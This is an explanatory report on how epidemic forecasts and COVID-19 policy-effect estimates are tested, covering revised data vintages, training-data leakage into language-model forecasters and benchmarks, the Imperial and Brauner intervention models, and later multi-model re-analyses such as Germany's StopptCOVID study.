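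Lemaitre and Lessler acknowledge that using corrected figures biases their retrospective comparison. The choice of settings can also introduce hindsight. They tried four mixtures of real and simulated seasons as training data and compared the results on 2023–24 and 2024–25, the same seasons as in the retrospective test. The best mixture, with 30% real data, had a total error of 647,816, and the other three had 9% to 12% more. A forecaster in autumn 2023 couldn't have known which mixture would do best. Using the figures available at the time would not remove this advantage. The settings would have to be chosen using earlier seasons only.

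Bracher and Funk recommend testing forecasts live where possible, and otherwise on carefully reconstructed vintages, meaning the data as they stood when the forecast would have been made. Archives of past snapshots already exist for some COVID-19 data. EpiBenchmark, an early software tool whose developers include Lemaitre, retrieves and freezes the right vintage so that others can repeat a test. Economists have long faced the same problem, because statistics offices also revise figures such as national output.

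### When a language model has read about the outcome

Correct vintages are not enough if the forecaster is a language model trained on text from after the event. Suppose a researcher in 2026 gives a language model US hospital admissions up to the end of November 2021, exactly as forecasters had them at the time, and asks for a forecast for January 2022. The model's training text probably includes thousands of articles about the Omicron wave, so it may predict a huge January surge that the admissions data did not suggest. The researcher can't remove what the model has already learned, and telling it to ignore anything after November 2021 doesn't help much, because nobody can easily check whether it did.

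Researchers can detect a revised figure by comparing two versions of a dataset, but they have no similar record of what a language model retained from its training data. A model that cannot reproduce any admission counts might still have learned that the winter was a bad one, which is enough to improve a forecast for that winter.

Knowledge of the outcome is less likely to affect ERA's forecasts than those of a language model that forecasts directly, because ERA's language model only writes the programs. It could still affect them if, for example, the model wrote a program that assumed a peak in the first week of January. ERA can also draw ideas from a search engine, which may return articles about the season in question. Bracher and Funk's results offer some reassurance, because ERA only matched the ensemble where the data hardly changed. If knowledge of the winter of 2024–25 had helped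 ERA much, it should have beaten the ensemble even there.

The problem becomes more serious when researchers compare language models of different ages. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA with several models on an influenza forecasting task, allowing 128 programs per run. The best program had a WIS of 93.07 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.70, or 22% lower, with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model may write better forecasting code. But if its training text covers more of the scoring period, some of the improvement could come from memory, and readers can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone.

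Leakage through training has already affected GIFT-Eval, a major benchmark that tests forecasting methods on 28 datasets from seven fields. The leaked data were numbers rather than text. Some entrants were foundation models, large models trained on huge collections of data series, which are supposed to forecast a new series "zero-shot", meaning without having trained on it. According to Aygün and colleagues, the benchmark changed its definition of "zero-shot" in August 2025 because of widespread leakage of test data into such models. They compared ERA with the May 2025 rankings, from before this change, so some of ERA's rivals may have had an unfair advantage.

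The most reliable way to prevent this is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament between AI programs and ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of AI programs trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. By summer 2026, a team of the ten best programs trailed by only 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance, although four of the professionals still beat every individual program. Memory of the outcomes can't explain the improvement, because the events hadn't happened when the programs answered.

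Researchers can get a faster answer by testing a language model on events that have already happened since its training text ended. Such a test soon goes out of date. The winter of 2025–26 is a fair test for a model whose training text ends in October 2025, but not for a successor trained on text from the following summer, so researchers need a later winter to compare the two fairly.

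## How the effects of lockdowns and other measures were estimated

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a lockdown, so researchers estimated the effects of lockdowns and other measures by comparing countries that introduced them on different dates and in different orders. Two of the best-known estimates come from closely related models. Seth Flaxman, Swapnil Mishra and colleagues at Imperial College London published the first model in *Nature* in June 2020. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues adapted it to cover more countries and more kinds of measure in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2020).

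### From the date of a measure to a count of deaths

Both teams began with a table of dates. For each country, every measure gets a 0 on each day before it came into force and a 1 from then on. The central equation turns these zeros and ones into a reproduction number:

R(t) = R0 × ∏ exp(−αᵢ × xᵢ(t))

Here R(t) is the reproduction number on day t, and R0 is its value before any measures. The variable xᵢ(t) is 1 if measure i is in force on day t and 0 if it is not. The coefficient αᵢ is the strength of that measure, which the researchers want to estimate. The sign ∏ means that the terms for all the measures are multiplied together. Before a measure starts, its term is exp(0), which is 1, so it does not change R. If its α is 0.69, the term becomes 0.5 once the measure starts, and R halves. An α of 0 means that the measure has no effect, and a negative α means that it speeds up the spread.

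The next step goes from R to infections. Leaving aside immunity, the formula in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, the Imperial team's technical note from April 2020, is:

c(t) = R(t) × the sum over all earlier days s of c(s) × g(t − s)

The number of new infections on day t is c(t), and g(t − s) is the share of a person's onward infections that happen t − s days after that person caught the virus. The team put the average gap at 6.5 days. Deaths then follow from infections:

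d(t) = IFR × the sum over all earlier days s of c(s) × π(t − s)

The expected number of deaths on day t is d(t). IFR is the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, and π(t − s) is the share of deaths that occur t − s days after infection. In the note, the average delay from infection to death is 22.9 days, with 5.1 days from infection to symptoms and 17.8 from symptoms to death. Brauner's team used confirmed cases as well as deaths, with an average delay of about 11 days from infection to confirmation.

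The model predicts deaths from the effects of the measures, but researchers have the reported deaths and want to estimate the effects. So a computer tries many combinations of R0, the α values and the initial number of infections, and compares the deaths each combination predicts with the reported deaths. It favours combinations that match well and are plausible under a "prior", a distribution the researchers choose before seeing the data. The spread of the α values in the favoured combinations gives the range for each effect.

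Roughly, if 500 people die on 20 April and the IFR is 1%, about 50,000 people caught the virus around 28 March. Repeating this calculation for every day shows when infections stopped growing, and the method attributes that change to the measures that started around then. But the delay from infection to death varies between people, with a standard deviation of about nine days implied by the note's figures, so people infected on the same day die over several weeks. A sudden drop in infections therefore appears as a gradual change in the death counts, and two measures introduced a few days apart would produce almost the same pattern of deaths.

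### What the model takes for granted

In the simplest version, a measure cuts R by the same percentage in every country, which lets researchers pool the countries' data. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, objects that lockdowns differed between countries. In France, people had to carry a document stating why they were out, and police made about 19 million checks in eight weeks. Police in England and Wales were supposed to explain and encourage first, and to use force only as a last resort. Yet the table of dates records both lockdowns as a 1. Later versions relax the assumption of equal effects with partial pooling, in which each country has its own effect but the effects cluster around a shared average.

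The model also assumes that effects multiply. If closing schools cuts R by 40%, it does so whether or not offices are open. Brauner and colleagues consider this plausible because a measure then reduces R by less in absolute terms when R is already low. But the assumption doesn't account for overlap between measures. A stay-at-home order already empties restaurants, so closing them as well may add very little.

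The model from Flaxman's team assumes that only the measures change R and that each one takes full effect on the day it starts. *Frequentist Inference for Semi-mechanistic Epidemic Models with Interventions* (2023) calls the first assumption reasonable if the period is short enough for other conditions, such as immunity, to stay roughly constant. In a commentary with the same title as the Nature paper, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) object that R must fall as people become immune, even without measures. That is true, but the April version of the model already allowed for it. The correction was also small, since Flaxman's team estimated that only 3.2% to 4.0% of people in the 11 countries it studied had caught the virus by 4 May.

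This defence depends on the IFR. If it were 0.1% instead of about 1%, the same deaths would imply ten times as many infections, and immunity would explain much more of the fall in R. The Imperial group's paper *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the model can't settle this from deaths alone, so researchers have to take an IFR from other evidence.

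The models also have to account for delays, such as the time from infection to death. If people died five days sooner after infection than a model assumes, infections began to fall five days later than it calculates, and it may attribute the fall to the wrong measure. The Imperial note uses a single fixed distribution for each delay, whereas Brauner's team allowed the average delays to vary.

### Eleven countries and 3.1 million deaths

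Flaxman's team used deaths up to 4 May 2020 in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK to estimate the effects of five measures: advice to keep a distance, self-isolation when ill, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. Pawson quotes the main results. Lockdown cut R by 81% (range 75% to 87%). The other measures were introduced so close together that the team could not identify their separate effects. All the measures together averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million).

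The second number is the difference between two totals. About 130,000 people had died by early May, according to CORDIS's *Lockdowns in Europe saved millions of lives, say researchers*, a summary from the EU's research information service, and the model estimated that 3.2 million would have died without any measures. The researchers got the larger total by, in effect, setting every x in the equation to 0, so that R stays at R0 except for the effect of immunity. In this scenario, nearly 1% of the population of the 11 countries dies by 4 May, and the survivors keep meeting each other as they did in February. Real people would have stayed at home long before that. Lloyd, an outside expert, made the same point in Science News' *Lockdowns may have averted 531 million coronavirus infections*, saying that people respond to what they see happening around them.

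So 3.1 million is a reasonable estimate of how many would have died if nobody had changed anything. It greatly overstates what governments achieved compared with leaving people to decide for themselves, although nobody knows by how much. The estimate also grows quickly as the period it covers gets longer. DW's *Coronavirus intervention may have saved 59,000 lives* reported the same team's first estimate, which was 59,000 deaths averted by 31 March, with a range of 21,000 to 120,000. Five weeks later the figure was about 50 times higher, largely because the hypothetical epidemic had kept growing.

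A 2020 summary from Imperial BRC, a research centre linked to the university, is less precise. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* credits lockdown with all of the estimated 3.1 million deaths averted, including 470,000 in the UK, although the calculation uses a scenario without any of the measures and so doesn't isolate the effect of lockdown. Pawson notes that the Belgian state cited the article in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

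The same study's simpler finding, that R had fallen below 1 in all 11 countries, is much more secure because it doesn't depend on which measures reduced transmission or what people would have done without them. A Johns Hopkins review of the study, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, judged this finding credible.

### Forty-one countries and seven measures

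Brauner's team wanted to separate the effects that Flaxman's team could not. Its study covered 34 European countries and seven others from 22 January to 30 May 2020, stopping earlier in any country that lifted a measure. Existing databases had gaps and wrong dates, so two researchers separately looked up every date. Each spent an average of an hour and a half per country, and they then resolved their differences. They recorded only legal restrictions, not advice.

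| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed, such as bars and gyms | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
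| Stay-at-home order, on top of everything else | 13% | −5% to 31% |
| All of them together | 77% | 67% to 85% |

The ranges are wide partly because they describe a measure's possible effect in any one country, which varies more than its average effect across countries. The stricter limits on gatherings include the looser ones, as do the stricter limits on businesses.

The central equation multiplies the effects of the measures to give the total. The strictest limit on gatherings leaves 58% of R, closing most businesses leaves 73% of that, closing schools and universities leaves 62%, and the stay-at-home order leaves 87%. The product is 0.23, a reduction of 77%. Brauner and colleagues suggest that some countries could have brought R below 1 without a stay-at-home order. With their average R0 of 3.3, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing high-risk businesses, schools and universities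 would bring R to 3.3 × 0.58 × 0.82 × 0.62, or about 0.97. That is so close to 1 that the same measures could easily have failed in a country where people mixed slightly more.

According to Brauner and colleagues, their 13% reduction for a stay-at-home order and the 81% that Flaxman's team found for lockdown measure different things. The 13% is for the order alone, once schools and businesses have already closed, whereas Flaxman's "lockdown" included the effects of several measures. The two studies have similar estimates for the whole package but differ on how much each measure contributed. A government deciding which restriction to drop first needs to know the effect of each one.

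### Two measures on the same day

Suppose a country closes its schools and bans public events on the same day, and R falls from 3.0 to 0.75. Together the measures have multiplied R by 0.25. Each may have halved it (0.5 × 0.5), or the ban may have caused the whole drop and the school closures none of it (0.25 × 1). Any two factors whose product is 0.25 give the same infections and deaths, so no amount of data from this country can show how much each measure contributed. In the equation, the data determine the sum α₁ + α₂, which is about 1.39, but not the two values separately.

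When the data can't separate the effects of two measures, the prior determines how the model divides the combined effect between them. The Imperial team's prior puts much of its weight on effects close to zero but allows a few very large ones. For two measures that always start together, this implies a roughly 70% chance that one of them accounts for more than nine-tenths of the combined α, but there is no way to tell which one. A different prior might favour an even split. Readers who look only at the estimated effects can easily mistake a consequence of the choice of prior for a finding about schools.

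A second country can help separate the two effects. If it bans events first and R falls from 3.0 to 1.5 before it closes the schools, the ban's factor is 0.5, and the school closure in the first country must have had a factor of 0.5 as well. This works only if the ban had the same effect in both countries, and it requires enough countries that acted in different orders. In the spring of 2020, most European governments introduced similar measures within a couple of weeks of each other. *Epidemia* (2021), a later software paper from the Imperial group, notes that Germany banned public events at the same time as it locked down.

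Brauner's larger dataset eased this problem. An average pair of measures had 504 days, totaled across countries, when one was in force without the other. The pair with the fewest such days, the gathering limits of 1,000 and 100 people, had 148. The effects of closing schools and universities still couldn't be separated, because only Iceland and Sweden closed universities alone, so the table gives one figure for both. That figure may also include effects outside classrooms, because parents took school closures as a sign that the situation was serious. The broad ranking of measures stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions. Some team members had already tested several such models in this way.

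The team also held out each country in turn and found that the model could forecast its epidemic with sensible uncertainty ranges for up to two months. This is good evidence for the estimated combined effect of the measures, but weaker evidence for the estimated effect of each one. A model that gets the combined effect right will forecast well in any country that adopts the usual set of measures, even if it badly misjudges how much each measure contributed.

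Some researchers no longer try to separate the effects of individual measures. In *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) estimate the combined effect of sets of measures over time. They note that measures interact, and that over longer periods growing immunity, new variants and the seasons also complicate the estimates.

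### Sweden and the last measure

Sweden never had a general lockdown. In March 2020 it advised people to keep their distance, work from home and avoid unnecessary travel. It banned gatherings of more than 50 people and closed schools only for students over 17, according to the summary in *Did the COVID‐19 pandemic impact on time trends in self‐poisoning in youth?*. Yet R fell below 1 there too, according to the Imperial model's own estimates. This should not have happened if lockdown caused nearly all of the fall in R everywhere else and each measure had the same effect in every country.

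The version in Nature dealt with Sweden by giving each country its own extra effect for the last measure it introduced, which was lockdown in most countries but a ban on public events in Sweden. In a critique that Nature published later in 2020, Soltesz and colleagues reran the team's code with and without this extra effect. With it, the model estimated that the events ban cut R by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries. Without it, the model could not reproduce the fall in Swedish deaths.

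Soltesz and colleagues then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last one, because this was open to interpretation. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and lowered the limit to 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the ban on public events. Older students moved to online teaching while younger children stayed in class, which may or may not count as closing schools. Whichever measure the researchers placed last got most of the credit for slowing the virus. They suspected that the same thing had happened elsewhere, and that lockdown looked so powerful because it came last. They accepted that the measures had slowed the virus, but argued that the data could not show how much any one of them, including lockdown, had contributed. They added that a government couldn't use such a model during an epidemic, because nobody knows at the time whether the latest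 measure will be the last.

Flaxman's group published a reply in the same journal. It argued, as *Epidemia* restates it, that effects have to vary between countries, because otherwise a single outlier such as Sweden would distort every country's estimates. *Epidemia* also refits the model to the 11 countries, letting every measure's effect vary by country, not just the last one's. Lockdown still has the largest average effect, and in the more thorough of two ways of fitting the model, it is the only measure whose uncertainty range excludes zero. The new fit accounts for Sweden partly through a lower R0 and partly through a large effect of the events ban, an effect the paper calls "most probably an artifact".

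The new fit shows that the result for lockdown did not depend on the special treatment of the last measure. It doesn't remove the suspicion about the order of the measures, because the dates and the prior are unchanged and lockdown still comes last. Brauner and colleagues agree with Soltesz on this point and attribute the instability to the smaller dataset. In December 2020 Bhatt and colleagues, who include Flaxman, said their central finding was that lockdown and the other measures together had controlled the first wave. The evidence supports that claim much better than it supports the estimate of 81% for lockdown alone.

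The main problem was a lack of identifiability, meaning that several explanations fitted the data equally well, so the model's good fit to the deaths in all 11 countries did not show that its estimates were right. Misspecification also contributed, because a model that assumed the same effects in every country could not account for Sweden. There is no sign of leakage.

### People who stayed at home before the order

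Even a perfect estimate of how far R fell would not show how much of the fall legal restrictions caused. Suppose news from Italy frightens people into avoiding each other, so that R falls from 3.0 to 1.5 in the week before a lockdown. The lockdown then halves it again, to 0.75. A model in which R can change only on the day of the order will estimate that the lockdown reduced R by 75%, when the true figure is 50%. The delay between infection and death varies, so a gradual fall in R and a sudden one produce similar curves of deaths, which makes the mistake hard to notice. Pawson mentions that British schools reported a marked drop in attendance before they officially closed.

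Voluntary change is therefore a difficult confounder, because the same bad news that frightens the public also prompts the government to act. Bhatt and colleagues tried to account for it with data on how much people moved around. In the 11 countries, movement fell at almost the same time as the measures came in, and shifting the measures' dates forwards or backwards did not improve the match. Adding movement to the model hardly changed the estimated effects of the measures, and lockdown's remained the largest. The measures also explained the changes in R far better than movement alone did.

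That is some evidence against a large voluntary change well before the orders. But movement data don't record whether two people who meet keep their distance, or whether someone with a cough stays away from an elderly relative. Bhatt and colleagues also accept that movement is partly a result of lockdown, so holding it constant removes some of the effect they want to measure. They therefore estimated the effect lockdown had through reduced movement, and found that it cut R by 18.3%. The uncertainty around that figure is unclear because the paper gives two inconsistent results. Its 95% range, 12.2% to 44.4%, is entirely above zero, but it puts the probability that the effect is above zero at only 89.6%.

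Sweden's influenza season provides a cruder check. *Abrupt termination of the 2019/20 influenza season following preventive measures against COVID-19* reports that the season ended suddenly in Denmark and Norway, which closed schools and day care, and also in Sweden, which relied mostly on advice. Influenza spreads much as COVID-19 does, so Swedes had evidently changed their behaviour a good deal without a lockdown. Italians or Britons might not have done the same.

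*What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a study that also used Sweden for comparison. Bendavid and colleagues compared Sweden and South Korea, which represented milder measures, with eight countries that had ordered people to stay at home and businesses to close. They found no clear extra benefit from the stricter measures in any of the eight. Flaxman replied in the post that failing to find an effect in noisy data does not show that there is none, and that later lockdowns, such as Ireland's, had effects that were obvious on a graph. Samir Bhatt objected to the use of case counts, since South Korea tested widely from the start while the UK tested mainly suspected cases in hospital.

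The post argues that a lockdown has an effect only relative to some alternative. An order to stay at home changes little, and adds little burden, if everyone is already doing so, but it may change a great deal if nobody is. Members of the Imperial group later used a more realistic alternative than people behaving as they had in February. *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (Mishra, Scott and colleagues, 2021) estimated what would have happened if each of the three countries had adopted another's policies. This comparison still assumes that Swedish advice would have affected people in Britain as it did Swedes. Bhatt wrote in the post that the difference between mandatory and voluntary measures was still very hard to estimate, and that doing so would require surveys of how far people complied.

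## Re-analyses of the policy data with many models

Researchers usually calculate the uncertainty range around an estimate by assuming that their model is right. They can check how much their results depend on that assumption by running the same data through many models. Four teams did this for the measures against COVID-19, using from three to nearly 100,000 models. One team called its results "remarkably robust", while another put "non-robust" in its paper's title.

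### Eight models and more than 600 conditions

In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) tested the results that Brauner's team had reported for 41 countries. The two teams shared several members. Sharma's team compared eight models on the same data, which covered nine measures from January to the end of May 2020.

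| Model | How it differs |
|---|---|
| Default | Brauner's model: effects multiply and are the same in every country |
| Additive effects | Each measure removes a fixed share of the original transmission |
| Different effects | Each measure's effect varies between countries |
| Noisy R | Random noise enters R instead of the daily growth rate |
| Discrete renewal | New infections depend on all recent ones, as in Imperial's model |
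| Deaths-only discrete renewal | The same, but without case counts |
| Flaxman | The same as the deaths-only model, but without transmission noise |
| Default without noise | The default model, but without transmission noise |

When several measures are in force, the estimate of R depends on whether a model adds or multiplies their effects. Suppose R starts at 3, with 25% of transmission in schools and 35% in businesses. If the effects add, closing both removes 60% of transmission and leaves R at 1.2. If they multiply, R is 3 × 0.75 × 0.65, or about 1.46.

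Transmission noise allows for changes in case counts that the dates of the measures don't explain. Each day, the model multiplies the growth of the epidemic by a random factor, usually close to 1. If a country suddenly starts detecting 20% more of its infections, a factor of 1.2 on that day raises all later case counts by 20%, without the estimated effects of the measures having to change. A model without this noise has random variation only in each day's reported count, which can't explain a lasting change, so it tends to attribute the change to whichever measure began at about the same time.

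Nobody knows the true effects, so the team judged the models with two indirect tests. It held out six countries, gave each model the first 14 days of their cases and deaths, and scored its predictions for the remaining days. It also hid one measure at a time, or added measures from an Oxford database, and recorded how far the estimates for the other measures moved. Transmission noise improved results on both tests, so the team dropped the two models without it.

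That choice makes the later finding of robustness a little less impressive, because models were kept partly for their stability. A constraint can also make a model stable. The additive model's estimates moved least in the second test, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to a rule that its effects can't add up to more than 100%.

One of the two dropped models was the team's version of the model by Flaxman's group at Imperial. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), a reviewer objected that the team had written its own version, which didn't match the original, even though the original's code was public. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the team replied, but still found the comparison somewhat unfair because the Imperial model could let every measure's effect vary by country.

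The team then varied the data and assumptions of the remaining six models. It left out each country in turn and changed the delays, the priors and the number of cases or deaths at which it began using a country's data. Together with the earlier tests, this produced more than 600 conditions. Closing schools and universities together was nearly always among the most effective measures, and stay-at-home orders and mask mandates were among the least effective. Closing most nonessential businesses was only modestly more effective than closing just the high-risk ones. Limits on gatherings had more effect when the permitted group was smaller, although the models gave different estimates of how much a limit of 100 people contributed.

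The model's assumptions partly determine the result for gatherings. The estimate for a stricter limit includes the effects of the looser ones, and the default prior gave each of these effects about an 80% chance of being positive.

Gavin Leech, one of the authors, later described the work more modestly, writing that the famous model's results depended "quite a lot" on analysis decisions and that the team's own model was "a bit more robust". His page on the Brauner study, *inferring npi effectiveness* (2021), gives a reduction of 0% to 25% from a stay-at-home order if schools, restaurants and big events were already closed.

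### An average over the situations in the data

That "if" matters, because a measure's effect depends on what else is in force. A mask mandate probably does more when people are still meeting each other. Most of the models assume that each measure has one fixed effect, and Sharma and colleagues proved a theorem about what they estimate when this is false. For the noisy-R model, with R known exactly and the other effects held fixed, the best estimate for measure i satisfies:

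exp(−αᵢ) = G(R) / G(R₋ᵢ)

G is the geometric mean over all days and countries in which measure i was in force. R is the actual reproduction number, and R₋ᵢ is the value the model would predict for the same days without measure i.

Suppose two countries order people to stay at home for the same number of days. In the first, other measures have already brought R down to 1.0, and the order cuts it by 10%, to 0.9. In the second, which has few other measures, the order halves R from 2.0 to 1.0. The geometric mean of R across the two countries is √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.95 with the order and √(1.0 × 2.0) = 1.41 without it. The ratio is 0.67, so the model estimates a reduction of 33%, which is wrong for both countries. If nine-tenths of the days came from the first country, the estimate would be 15%.

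A second theorem covers the default model, which gives more weight to days when R would otherwise have been high. In the example with equal numbers of days, this weighting would raise the estimate to about 35%.

The theorem helps with interpretation because it shows what the estimate would mean even with perfect data. One reviewer had questioned its use, since nobody ever knows the true R. In spring 2020, governments almost always ordered people to stay at home after several other measures were already in force. The low ranking of these orders therefore means that they added little at that stage. It does not show what an order would do as a government's first measure. The same limit applies to mask mandates, which in these data always came on top of several other measures.

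### Confounders that nobody recorded

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the original manuscript called all its high-level conclusions "highly robust" without testing the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of measures and the spread of the virus. The reviewer thought the assumptions it did test were unlikely to affect the conclusions. The revised paper toned down the claim and added a sensitivity analysis for confounding, based on a method by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. The reviewer accepted it as "a reasonable and appropriate choice".

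The team hid one recorded measure at a time to create an artificial confounder. If the remaining estimates hardly move, an unrecorded factor of similar strength would probably not have moved them much either. According to the paper's supplement, a stronger factor, or one that coincided more closely with the measures, could distort the estimates more. People's own decisions to stay at home may well have been such a factor. Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat their estimates as causal effects or as final.

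### Lockdown with and without data on movement

*Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) compared only three models, two of them from Imperial College, but still found that the estimated effects of interventions depended on the model. It applied all three to the 11 countries in the original Imperial study and three more, over two periods.

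| Model | What R depends on | Finding on lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1, which Imperial used for Europe | Dates of measures | The most effective measure in the original 11 countries |
| 2, which Imperial used for the US | How much people moved around | Little or no benefit, because R was usually very low before it began |
| 3, a combination | Both | No consistent effect, although banning public events helped |

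Part of this disagreement arises because the models estimate different effects, so both can be right. A model that includes only the lockdown dates estimates lockdown's total effect. One that also includes data on people's movement estimates only the effect that didn't come from changes in movement.

That could explain the third model's result but not the second's, which depends on timing. If R had already fallen by the time lockdown began, lockdown can't have caused that fall.

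Statistical measures of fit favoured the movement model over both periods. But movement data change from day to day, while a lockdown enters the model as a single step from 0 to 1, so movement might track R more closely even if lockdown had caused most of the change in movement. Bhatt and colleagues at Imperial had reported the opposite result for the original 11 countries, where the dates of measures explained R far better than movement did. The two teams used closely related models on mostly the same countries but disagreed about which model the data supported. Their disagreement supports the claim by Chin and colleagues that the estimated effect of lockdown depends heavily on the model, but it doesn't show that lockdown had no effect.

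### Germany's official study

The most consequential re-analysis concerns StopptCOVID, the German government's evaluation. The health ministry commissioned it in 2020 from the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, and outside collaborators. In late 2021 the constitutional court treated commissioning the study as partly fulfilling lawmakers' duty to investigate whether restrictions were proportionate. The results appeared in mid-2023 without peer review. Critics questioned the methods, but the institute didn't release its data and code until April 2024, after considerable political pressure.

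Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2026) then reproduced the official results almost exactly in *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects* and found two statistical problems with them. StopptCOVID had used regression, which finds the weighted combination of variables that best matches an outcome, in this case the logarithm of R in each of the 16 states from March 2020 to August 2021. The regression included 51 variables for measures and holidays, plus terms for vaccination, the season and new variants.

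The first problem was that the model's errors were correlated from one day to the next. If R was above the prediction on Monday, it was nearly always above it on Tuesday too. The Durbin-Watson statistic measures this:

DW = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

Here eₜ is the difference between the actual and predicted values on day t. The statistic is roughly 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between one day's error and the next day's, so it is about 2 if the errors are independent and near 0 if each error is close to the one before. In every German state the statistic was about 0.2 or less, so r was about 0.9 or higher.

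Errors like these mean the data contain much less information than the number of days suggests. As a rough guide, if r is 0.9 and the correlation fades steadily over time, an average over the study's 549 days is about as precise as an average of 29 independent values. Some of this correlation was inevitable because the study calculated R from seven-day totals, so neighbouring days shared most of their data. StopptCOVID calculated its ranges as if every day were independent.

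The second problem was that measures overlapped. Researchers use the variance inflation factor (VIF) to measure this:

VIF = 1 / (1 − q)

Here q is the share of the variation in one measure that the other variables can predict. If shops, schools and the other variables predict 99% of the variation in restaurant closures, the VIF is 100, and the uncertainty range is ten times as wide as it would be if restaurants had closed independently of the rest. By a common rule of thumb, a VIF above 10 is serious, and some of the German measures exceeded 100. The guide *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) had warned of this problem, giving the example of mask mandates paired with limits on gatherings.

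StopptCOVID had also estimated the delay between a measure and its effect from the data, and the best-fitting delay was minus one day. Taken literally, this means measures worked the day before they came into force. This could happen if people changed their behaviour ahead of the rules. Müller and colleagues consider the negative delay a problem but kept it, because their paper was the first of three planned stages and dealt only with the statistics.

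### What nine methods found

The team re-estimated the effects with nine methods. Three kept the official estimates and recalculated only the uncertainty ranges, which became much wider after allowing for correlated errors in different ways. The other six could also change the estimates. One subtracted changes that happened in all the states at once, another fitted the case counts directly instead of R, and a third was a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees.

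Two of the methods often gave ranges as narrow as the official ones, but when they did, their results frequently disagreed with the official study's. Müller and colleagues suspect that one of the two methods did not fully correct for correlated errors.

The effects of vaccination and the season were clear under nearly every method. The best candidates for a real effect among the measures were restrictions in public spaces and on nightlife, services and childcare, and the team thought the statistical evidence was strongest for public spaces. But several methods attributed part of that effect to physical distancing rules, which had also come in early. The data could not establish any effect for most other measures. The data also did not support StopptCOVID's claim that stricter versions of a measure worked better than milder ones.

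Müller and colleagues think these problems are common. They screened 338 papers from a Royal Society evidence review, along with some other prominent studies, and found that many ignored correlated errors or handled them poorly. One example is *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), a study of Europe's second wave on which members of the Imperial and Brauner teams collaborated. Müller and colleagues count it among the more carefully designed studies but still call its treatment of correlated errors non-rigorous.

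Their own analysis has limits besides the assumptions it inherited. For example, the dataset wrongly showed no childcare restrictions in the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in 2020. The study also isn't fully independent of the one by Chin's team, because Ioannidis and Cripps co-wrote both. Four of the eight authors disclosed in the January 2025 preprint that they had signed a call for a non-partisan review of Germany's pandemic policy.

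### Testing a method on a known answer

Real data can't show which of the nine methods is right, so Müller and colleagues ran an injection-recovery test, in which researchers plant a known effect in artificial data and check whether a method finds it. They treated StopptCOVID's estimates as true, generated the values of R that would follow in each state, and applied every method to those values.

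Six methods recovered the planted effects. The random forest and two methods designed to cope with overlapping variables did not. They mostly shrank the largest effects towards zero, and some of them reversed the sign of the effect for one level of COVID-19 testing rules. Their results therefore can't refute StopptCOVID, because they would have differed from its estimates even if those had been right. The three methods could still be useful on real data, where shrinking may remove noise. The team based its conclusions mainly on the six methods that recovered the planted effects.

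However, five of the six were bound to recover the effects because they use the same basic equation as StopptCOVID, so the test only checked them for programming errors. The test also can't show whether StopptCOVID's equation describes a real epidemic, because the researchers used that equation to generate the data.

Vaccination provides a better check, because trials and follow-up studies had measured its effect separately. A corrected version of the method that fits case counts implied that vaccines were about 90% effective against infection, which Müller and colleagues call roughly consistent with those studies. They had described the preprint's figure of 75% the same way, so this check is loose.

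The method that subtracts changes common to all the states found almost no effect from restrictions in public spaces, but this is weak evidence that the restrictions didn't work. The method's range for the effect of vaccination also included zero, because all the states vaccinated people at about the same pace, leaving little difference to compare. A method that can't reliably detect the effect of vaccines could also miss the effect of closing a park or a school.

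### Nearly 100,000 models

Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel took the approach furthest in a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*. They ran regressions relating the strictness of national policies to later cases, infections and deaths. They varied the policy, the outcome, the period, the delay and whether each country had its own baseline, for nearly 100,000 combinations. The estimated effects were rarely statistically significant and could be helpful or harmful, with no clear pattern. They write in *100,000 models show that not much was learned* (Patel and Bendavid, 2024), an article for the news site STAT, that they had expected to find some consistently helpful policies.

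Goldhaber-Fiebert (2024), in *Analysis of Potential Biases and Validity of Studies Using Multiverse Approaches*, argues that counting models this way can hide a real effect. (A "multiverse" analysis runs every combination of choices.) He simulated 2,500 models of a policy that works, but only about 4% of the models were close to the true causal process. With his settings, about 93% of those models would show a benefit, but only about 6% of all the models would. A reader who looked only at the overall count would conclude that the policy was harmful.

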